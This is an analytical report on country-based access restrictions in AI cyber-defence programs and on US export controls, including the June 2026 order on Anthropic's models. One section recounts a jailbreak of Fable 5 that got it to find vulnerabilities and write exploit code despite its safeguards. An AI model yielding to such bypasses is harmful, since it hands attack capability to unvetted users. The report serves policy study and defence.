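# Regional restrictions in AI access programs, and whether geography is a proxy for risk

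## What AI access programs are and how they differ by country

In an AI access program, a developer gives approved users models or settings that the public does not get. The programs most relevant to this report concern computer security. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, runs one called Daybreak. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began another, called Project Glasswing, in April 2026.

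Some AI access programs and AI products have regional restrictions, which are rules that make access depend on a country, whether through a user's location, residence or nationality or through a company's ownership. These rules matter most for models that can find and exploit software flaws, because wrongly granting access may help an attacker, and wrongly refusing it may leave a hospital or a power company with flaws that it could have repaired.

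### Why the same request can come from a defender or an attacker

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Someone has to find a vulnerability before it can be repaired, and the surest way to show that it is real is often to write an exploit. Attackers begin with the same steps, so security tools are dual-use, meaning they are useful for both defence and attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to issue a patch or from someone about to break in, since anyone can write "my code" whether or not they own it.

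A developer could treat everyone alike by refusing all such requests or answering all of them. Refusing them all would stop attackers who depend on its model, but it would also stop defenders. OpenAI concedes that restrictions of this kind have long created friction for good-faith work. It also expected other providers to offer models with similar capabilities before long, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If that is right, a blanket refusal would deprive defenders of a good tool while attackers switched to other models. Answering every request would immediately give intruders the same help as defenders, with no record of who the intruders were.

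Whether a security request is legitimate depends mostly on facts outside its text: who is asking, whose system it is, and whether the owner has agreed. Access programs therefore take a middle course between refusing all such requests and answering them all. They find out something about the user and then offer reduced refusals, a setting under which a model declines fewer security requests from approved users. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argues that risk depends on the user, the signals of trust around that user and the level of access, as well as on the model.

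OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how much responses can change with the level of access. In its example, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. With ordinary settings, GPT-5.5 refused or offered safer substitutes, such as a scanner that checks for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model built a deliberately vulnerable test server and an exploit to run against it. When asked to try the exploit on a live website, GPT-5.5 with trusted access instead proposed checks on systems the user owned, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller group of partners, wrote the attack and confirmed it on a test service.

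OpenAI trained that variant mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. Approval therefore mostly gives users permission to use abilities that the public model already has, and OpenAI decides whom to trust with them. Even for users with trusted access, OpenAI's safeguards still block credential theft, malware deployment and the exploitation of other people's systems.

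An identity check gives the developer a person to hold responsible, an account to close, and a few facts from which to guess at the risk, including the country on the person's passport. It does not reveal whether that person means harm.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity by submitting a photo of a government ID. Willison (2026) noted that a company called Persona processed these submissions. Researchers and teams who needed more permissive models could ask to join a separate, invitation-only program.

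On 14 April OpenAI added more tiers and said it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests and could examine compiled software for flaws without its source code. That model went first to a limited set of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published two days later, states the premise that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

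The program now has two approved tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The new name was in use by about July, to judge from *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), an August thread on OpenAI's forum in which a user describes having held Blue approval for more than a month. OpenAI recommends Blue to most security teams, for work such as code review, malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch holds. Red is for advanced security assessments that the system's owner has authorized, and for controlled vulnerability research. What a user can do depends on the model as well as the tier:

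| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported general models | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user belongs to a Red-approved organization | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
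| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Blue. Red is open to organizations, with few exceptions, but individuals cannot apply. Only Red reduces refusals on the newest general models, so a researcher who works alone has to use older models for the sensitive part of the job.

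Individuals and organizations also apply differently. An individual must be at least 18 and, according to OpenAI, needs a paid plan, stricter login protections and a physical security key before the identity check can start. Losing one of these can mean losing approval. OpenAI attributes the removals of August 2026 instead to a technical issue in its own verification process. For an organization, an administrator submits the application. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a review that may follow, in which Persona verifies the business and OpenAI then runs its own checks of eligibility and suitability. An organization that wants Red goes through its OpenAI account representative.

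When reviewing applications, OpenAI weighs factors such as identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. A contract or purchase does not guarantee a place. After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for the right people or projects, and it must be on for each request that uses it. Approved users may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers.

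### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software before others had comparable tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that month that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for wide release, while OpenAI was focusing on verifying a much larger number of users. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

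The group still grew quickly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June, when the company announced about 150 new organizations based in more than 15 countries. This brought the total to about 200, a figure that The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* also gives. The figure of 150 that people often quote as the program's size counts only the new organizations.

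For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimates that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Many are vendors whose software other organizations, including governments, rely on, and the partners include industries that the first group barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic considers how much granting access would improve defence, whereas OpenAI's identity check assesses how far to trust the recipient. A small firm with an impeccable record could therefore pass OpenAI's check but not qualify for Anthropic's program.

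Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the public model, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards against hacking, while Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to users who already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic has kept that split for later versions, but the way it admits users has become more like OpenAI's. It announced an expanded Cyber Verification Program in a 6 October update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). The program has three tiers, and security teams apply for one based on the work they do. Glasswing members move into the Specialized Access tier.

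### Five kinds of regional restriction

An AI access program does not by definition need rules about countries, but such rules enter at several points and take at least five forms.

- A supported-country list is a developer's published list of the countries and territories where its service may be used. OpenAI publishes one for its API, the interface through which other software calls its models, and may block or suspend an account that uses the service from a place not on the list.
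- A program may be closed in some regions where the ordinary product is open. Daybreak "isn't available in every region", OpenAI writes, though people whose accounts cannot get it can still use ChatGPT.
- An ownership rule excludes a company because of who owns it, even if it operates in a supported country. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars, among others, companies more than half owned by firms with headquarters in unsupported regions.
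- A nationality rule looks at citizenship. The US directive described in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) barred any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from two models until the government lifted it on 30 June 2026.
- A list of partner countries works the other way round and names those that may come in. In June 2026 delegates at the G7 summit discussed a "trusted partners" scheme of this sort with US officials, according to The Star's *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), though the partners might have been companies instead of countries.

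That last form can also exist in practice without a written rule. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a Financial Times report that the June expansion of Glasswing included organizations from countries friendly to the United States, among them Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. In its own announcement, Anthropic says it chose the partners because their software is important, and that it intends to extend the program's geographical reach much further. The list of countries is consistent with a preference for allies, but also with where vendors of widely used software are based or which organizations could meet the security requirements.

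The forms of regional restriction exclude different people, so calling a tool "restricted by region" does not specify who is excluded or why. A South Korean engineer working in California would be eligible under a location rule, but the June directive excluded her and would have done so even if she worked for Anthropic. A company that operates in a supported country but has a parent company in an unsupported one passes if the developer looks only at where the service is used. It fails under an ownership rule, even if all its staff are citizens of the country where they work. An independent researcher may find that ChatGPT is available in their home country but Daybreak is not.

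Anthropic and OpenAI give different reasons for their regional restrictions. Anthropic defends its ownership rule by saying that some governments can compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. If so, the risk comes from the country's laws, and it remains when the company operates abroad, even if its staff are honest. OpenAI links the unavailability of Daybreak to its current identity verification and eligibility requirements. This could reflect a much narrower concern, such as being unable to verify documents from some places well enough. The country would then be a proxy, an easily observed trait used in place of one that matters but is hard to observe. Better document checks would remove the reason for that restriction, but they would not reduce a government's power over a company. Judging whether a regional restriction is too strict or not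 strict enough therefore requires first knowing whether the country itself creates the risk or is a proxy for something the developer could check directly.

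## Finding out which restrictions the law requires

The law requires some restrictions, and developers choose others. A developer can drop a restriction it chose, but if the law forbids it to serve someone, it can do so only with a licence or after a change in the law, however weak the case for the rule may be. A refused applicant may see the same message either way. To find out which kind of restriction applies, one has to find the legal text, if there is one, and compare it with what the developer did.

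Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, so US law matters most here. Sanctions and export controls are the parts of it most likely to restrict foreign access to an AI model.

### Sanctions, export controls and deemed exports

Sanctions restrict dealings with particular people, companies or governments, and sometimes with nearly everyone in a country. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers the US ones, mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Because sanctions depend on who the other party is, they can forbid a service that is harmless in itself. The office also treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own half or more of it. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based services. The essay also points out that the act does not let the President control "informational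 materials". A model's answers arguably fall into that category, so this limit might protect AI services.

The main US export controls are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. Whether a company needs a licence under them depends first on the item being transferred, and also on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The Bureau usually sets licence requirements by publishing a rule, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a certain transaction. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that these letters take effect immediately, without the usual public comment, and that the Bureau had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

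Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country, even if it never leaves the United States. For example, if an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip-making instructions to an Indian colleague on a work visa, that counts as an export to India.

This works as a nationality rule with one large exception, which is that the regulations do not count lawful permanent residents (green-card holders) as foreign persons. The June 2026 directive would therefore have excluded a South Korean engineer in California only if she did not have a green card.

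### The country tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious US attempt to sort the world's countries for AI purposes never took practical effect. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights of the most advanced models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The rule divided countries into what most commentators described as three tiers:

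- The United States and 18 close partners, among them Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, could obtain advanced chips with few limits.
- Most other countries, including Brazil, India and Poland, faced caps on how much computing power they could import without special approval.
- For Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, the Bureau would normally refuse a licence.

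Congress's auditor, the GAO, gives 15 May 2025 as the main deadline for companies to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told his enforcement officials not to enforce it. But its worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the Bureau formally removed the rule on 19 November 2026. The law firm Pillsbury noted that, while the rule remained, companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take in ignoring it.

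Even if the rule had been in force, it would not have determined which foreigners could use a model on Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers, because it controlled model weights. Someone who uses a model through a website or an API never receives the weights.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing, found a jailbreak, or a way to prompt Fable 5 that gets around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit.

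Officials and Anthropic then spent about a day in tense calls. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior official described the order as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

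At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to send either model out of the United States, to transfer it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person in the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026), Anthropic could apply for individual licences through the Bureau's online portal, citing the letter. The requirement would last until the Bureau sent another letter.

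The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter imposing this requirement had gone through no such review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). Members of both parties at the hearing questioned how the Bureau worked. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to all.

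#### How serious the bypass was

Sacks said the jailbreak had enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", while Anthropic called it narrow. In its first statement, the company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon findings. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

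Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those other public models already posed. Kessler, speaking for the government, told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and referred to risk assessment done elsewhere in the Commerce Department. S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no findings from that assessment.

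The public evidence about what the Amazon researchers demonstrated therefore favours Anthropic. The government had a better argument about future jailbreaks. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so a broader jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given the public the abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, meaning one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, though it was counting on monitoring to catch anyone who used it.

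None of this had much to do with nationality. An American could have used the same prompts and would have kept access under the letter. Commerce probably wrote a nationality rule because export law lets it control transfers to foreign persons but doesn't clearly let it recall a model from everyone.

Anthropic objected to the process as much as to the facts. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no leading developer could release anything. The company was also in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. These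 circumstances are a reason to want published criteria, though they do not show that the order was a reprisal.

#### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets the Bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave a factual basis for concern about that risk. But the law firm considers it unprecedented to require a licence on that basis for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

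Both provisions also apply only when there is an export or a similar transfer, and it is doubtful that someone who types a prompt and reads the reply has received one. The weights stay on the developer's servers. The Bureau said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the Bureau power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the Bureau already had that power.

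The first of two counterarguments relies on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. If a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, then access might amount to releasing the technology. The rebuttal in Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations expressly exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule. The Bureau has also said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

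The other argument, which Rozenshtein considers, is that the model's answers are the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. This theory is more promising because users clearly receive the answers. But it would support a control only on dangerous answers, and the letter covered the models as a whole. To justify that broader control, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, so the dispute would again depend on the facts about the jailbreak.

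The case against the order therefore looks stronger for ordinary users than for the foreign Anthropic employees who handle the weights directly, because weights are much closer to what export law has always meant by technology. But applying the order to those employees could have kept some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards away from the model.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the requirement by letter a week later. Anthropic could hardly have waited for a court to rule, since violating the order carried civil and criminal penalties. Even if an order's validity is doubtful, the company that receives it is legally bound to comply until the order is withdrawn or struck down.

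#### What Anthropic did beyond the letter

The letter required Anthropic to exclude foreign persons. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

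Checking account holders' passports would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many companies build a model into their own tools through its API. A Canadian employee of an American customer could therefore reach Fable 5 through an office program without an Anthropic account. This gave Anthropic a good practical reason to shut out its American users, even though the law did not name them. A developer that already knew which of its users were American might have kept serving them.

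The letter also did not name Claude Mythos Preview, the older model in Project Glasswing, and some participants kept using it. Techzine reports that Dragos, an industrial security firm, confirmed it still had access, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which had been about to join, learned that access was no longer possible. Anthropic did not explain the difference. The letter required it to refuse ENISA the newer Mythos 5, but the wording did not require it to refuse Mythos Preview. If Anthropic was refusing ENISA the older model, that was its own decision, perhaps made out of caution.

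### How the order ended

The government lifted the restriction in two steps. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered more than 100 organizations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the terms, which covered the organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the recipients as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Access now depended on the user's employer rather than their nationality, so a German engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5, while a German bank that was not on the list could not. Fable 5 remained unavailable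 to everyone.

Commerce ended the licence requirement for both models in a third letter on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Commerce based the decision partly on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how Anthropic releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to restore the requirement if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or circumstances changed. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

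Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so the settlement makes the service somewhat worse for users everywhere.

Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to US organizations that the government had approved, as Newsday (2026) reported. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, domestic and international. No licence requirement applied by then, so any foreign partner still waiting on 1 July was held up by an understanding between Anthropic and the government. Anthropic could have ended that understanding at any time, but doing so would have risked another letter.

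### OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

On the day of the second letter, OpenAI announced that it would limit its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to a "small group of trusted partners" at the administration's request. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that the group consisted of roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name, and that the administration had approved them. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government.

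There was no licence requirement in this case. An executive order of 2 June had set out a framework for developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and it called participation voluntary. Officials had not yet worked out the details. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold and that it expected broader release within weeks. It added that it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

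Users of both companies could not access a new model unless their organization was on a list that the government had seen or approved. But Anthropic faced legal penalties if it served a foreign national, whereas OpenAI had agreed to a request. It is hard to judge how freely OpenAI agreed, because it had just seen a rival lose two products overnight. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew that the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

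### The rules in December 2026

As of December 2026, US export rules contain no general ban on foreign nationals using an AI model that runs on a developer's servers. Sanctions apply, as they do to other services. The June executive order is voluntary by its own terms, and Commerce can still revive the requirement for Anthropic's two models. Because "is informed" letters are confidential, outsiders cannot rule out that other developers have received them. The text of the June letter is public because Bloomberg published it.

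The newest rule with "remote access" in its title, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concerns chips and took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

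Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rates just under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The Bureau attached the licence to the chips, whose shipment it can clearly control, and so avoided the question of whether remote use is an export.

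The same rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because the Bureau sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are made, so the licence requirement depends on both ownership and location. The rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

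Little of this directly affects people applying to an access program. A licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia does not stop OpenAI from approving a Malaysian researcher for Daybreak, and a developer could not cite the rule as its reason for rejecting her. The ownership test is more like Anthropic's policy on companies owned from unsupported regions, but it covers bulk computing power and does not require Anthropic to refuse every such company a Claude account. A developer that serves very large customers from rented data centers has more to check, since the rule also covers "indirect" access to computing power.

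### A procedure for separating law from choice

Anyone who has to design or judge a regional restriction can work through it in this order.

1. **Name the legal instrument.** This means a statute, a section of the regulations or a dated letter, and a phrase such as "for compliance reasons" is not enough. Check that it is in force, which the Diffusion Rule was for a long time only on paper. If the instrument is confidential, ask at least which agency issued it and when.
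2. **Write down whom and what it covers,** using its own definitions. The June letter did not reach green-card holders or Mythos Preview.
3. **Look for a licence route.** Find out who can apply, whether any exemption already covers the user, and whether the developer has applied.
4. **Find the end date,** or the event that would end the restriction. If there is neither, set a date to check again.
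5. **Subtract all this from what the developer does in practice.** Whatever remains is the developer's own choice, and the developer has to justify it.

Applied to the restrictions described so far, the procedure gives these results:

| Restriction | Legal instrument and persons covered | Licence route and end | The developer's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 12 June | Commerce letter to Anthropic; all foreign persons | Individual licences; no end date, withdrawn on 30 June | Excluding Americans as well, for lack of a nationality check |
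| Mythos 5 for foreign Glasswing partners on 1 July | None after 30 June | No licence needed; no date given | Holding back access while coordinating with the government |
| GPT-5.6 Sol preview | None; a government request | No licence needed; OpenAI expected it to last weeks | The whole restriction |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Anthropic's own terms | No licence needed; no end date | The whole rule, except where sanctions or export controls bar a particular company |
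| Daybreak's absence from some regions | OpenAI cites its verification and eligibility requirements, not a law | None named | The whole restriction, unless OpenAI can name a law |

Government requests are hard to classify because a developer that agrees to one has made a choice, but one it might not have made alone. If it records the result only as its own policy, outsiders cannot tell which official to question. The developer should record who asked, when, and what it agreed to, even if it cannot publish the names of the approved users.

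## Stating and testing the reason for a regional limit

When a developer chooses to restrict access by region, its reason should determine the rule's terms. A developer worried about spies may want to refuse a government's contractors in every country. A developer that cannot check a country's identity cards has no reason to refuse a citizen who also holds a passport it can check.

Two questions help show whether a reason supports a country rule. The first is whether the reason still applies to someone from that country whose identity, employer and past work the developer has confirmed. If it doesn't, the country is a proxy, and the developer should give such people a way to get access. The second is whether the rule would miss a dangerous person elsewhere. If it would, the developer needs other controls anyway, and should credit the country rule only with preventing misuse that those controls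 would not have stopped.

| Reason | Rule it would justify | Does it apply to a well-vetted person from there? | Does the rule miss dangerous people elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state actors | Refuse people who work for that state, wherever they are | No, if the evidence does not come from the state itself | Yes, including agents who pose as foreigners |
| Companies that a government can compel | Refuse companies under that government's control | Yes, if the person works for such a company | Yes |
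| Distillation by competitors | Ban the training of rival models and look for signs of it | No, unless the person works for a rival laboratory | Yes, rivals in supported countries |
| Identity checks that do not work | Refuse documents the developer cannot check, until it has another method | No | Yes, anyone with good documents |
| Local regulation | Withhold the service where local law prevents it | Yes | Yes, but that is not its purpose |
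| Limited staff or computing capacity | Set a cap or a waiting list | Yes, until there is room | Yes, but that is not its purpose |

### OpenAI's block of July 2024

In June 2024 OpenAI told users by email that from 9 July it would do more to block API traffic from places not on its supported-country list. Shi (2024), in *US’ OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China*, reported that the list included 188 countries and regions but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao. BNN Bloomberg (2024) described the change as enforcement of an existing policy. Until then, developers in China had been able to use the API even though the Chinese government blocked ChatGPT.

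GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* noted that OpenAI had given no specific reason for the decision and that neither government had forced it, and guessed that the move was "prophylactic". The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* connected the decision with OpenAI's efforts against propaganda and hacking. Both explanations are journalists' interpretations. OpenAI's current help page, *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?*, still says only that the company does not support every country. OpenAI's list of supported countries includes Eritrea and Turkmenistan, so the company does not exclude all authoritarian governments.

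Unless the company gives its reason for a regional limit, outsiders cannot judge whether a trustworthy hospital in Hong Kong should have had an exception, or what would have to change for the company to add Hong Kong to the list.

The effects of the block are easier to assess. The Decoder describes a developer who received a warning about traffic from unsupported regions and tried to comply, but could not tell which API keys were responsible. After the developer asked repeatedly, OpenAI's support team said the traffic came from China or Hong Kong. It apparently ran through a single app that accounted for about 5% of the total.

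*OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* reports that Microsoft continued to serve customers in Hong Kong through its Azure cloud, which also sells OpenAI's models. OpenAI never said the block was meant to keep its models from dangerous users there, but if it was, it left a large gap. Meanwhile, Chinese competitors offered developers millions of free tokens, the units of text they charge by, to switch.

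### Hostile state actors

An intelligence service or its contractors can open ordinary accounts and use a model to write phishing messages or debug malicious code. The Decoder reports that in February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft identified five such groups, from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and deleted their accounts. The groups had gained access even though none of these countries was on OpenAI's list of supported countries. OpenAI also found covert propaganda operations run from Russia, China and Iran, and from Israel, which is on the list.

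This reason would justify refusing people who work for a hostile state, wherever they live. To justify excluding a whole country, the developer must also claim that it cannot tell the state's agents from everyone else there. That may well be true for an ordinary chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but it is less convincing for an access program that already looks into each applicant's employer and work.

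A better argument for treating applicants from a hostile state differently is that an identity check relies on the government that issued the document. That government can give its own agents real passports in false names, or register a real company for them to work at. Ordinary vetting is therefore weakest against the agents the restriction is meant to keep out.

But the developer can ask for evidence that the state does not control, such as years of published security research or a reference from a foreign software company to which the applicant has reported flaws. A researcher with that record should not be excluded because of where she lives. A country block would still stop attackers who don't try to hide, but it would do little to stop an agent with a foreign passport and a rented server abroad.

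### Companies that a government can compel

Vetting does little to address Anthropic's concern about legal compulsion, which applies regardless of "the personal preferences of the individuals" at a company. Even if a developer confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore had an honest and capable security team, the authorities in Beijing could still order the parent company to hand over whatever the team found. In a program such as Project Glasswing, that could include a list of unpatched flaws in widely used software. An exception for well-vetted staff would therefore defeat the purpose of the rule.

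In September 2025, Anthropic barred all organizations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from unsupported jurisdictions, whether or not owners there held a majority. The rule also counts indirect stakes. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had cut off API traffic from China a year earlier. Anthropic's new step was to restrict Chinese-controlled companies in other countries.

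#### The clarification of November 2026

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a policy that took effect on 12 November and was mostly meant to clarify existing rules. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the regional restriction covers any entity that is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that is controlled or majority-owned by people or organizations there. The 50% ownership test from 2025 mentioned only companies as owners, but its broader wording about control could already have covered a wealthy individual.

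Russian media reported the policy as a new ban on employees of Russian companies. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the archived versions and found that the list of supported countries had not changed since May. Meduza summarizes the rules as covering employees of companies registered in an unsupported region, even if the employees work elsewhere. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) adds that the restriction on Russian-controlled organizations extends to cloud platforms. This extension fits Anthropic's reason, since a government can compel a company regardless of which supplier the company uses. It also closes the kind of gap that Azure left in OpenAI's block.

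#### Where the reason and the rule part ways

Anthropic's rules also bar anyone physically in an unsupported region, such as a freelance programmer in Moscow. The Russian government might put pressure on him too, but Anthropic makes this argument only about companies. In its 2025 statement, Anthropic cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks" as the reason for its regional restrictions, but does not specify which risks apply in which regions.

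The argument also depends on a judgement about governments. The US government can compel companies too, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. Anthropic distinguishes governments that are authoritarian and adversarial from others, and says it wants advanced AI to serve democratic interests. Many people will agree, but a company that sorts countries this way should publish its criterion, such as whether a firm can challenge a government order in an independent court. The 2025 statement gives China as its only example.

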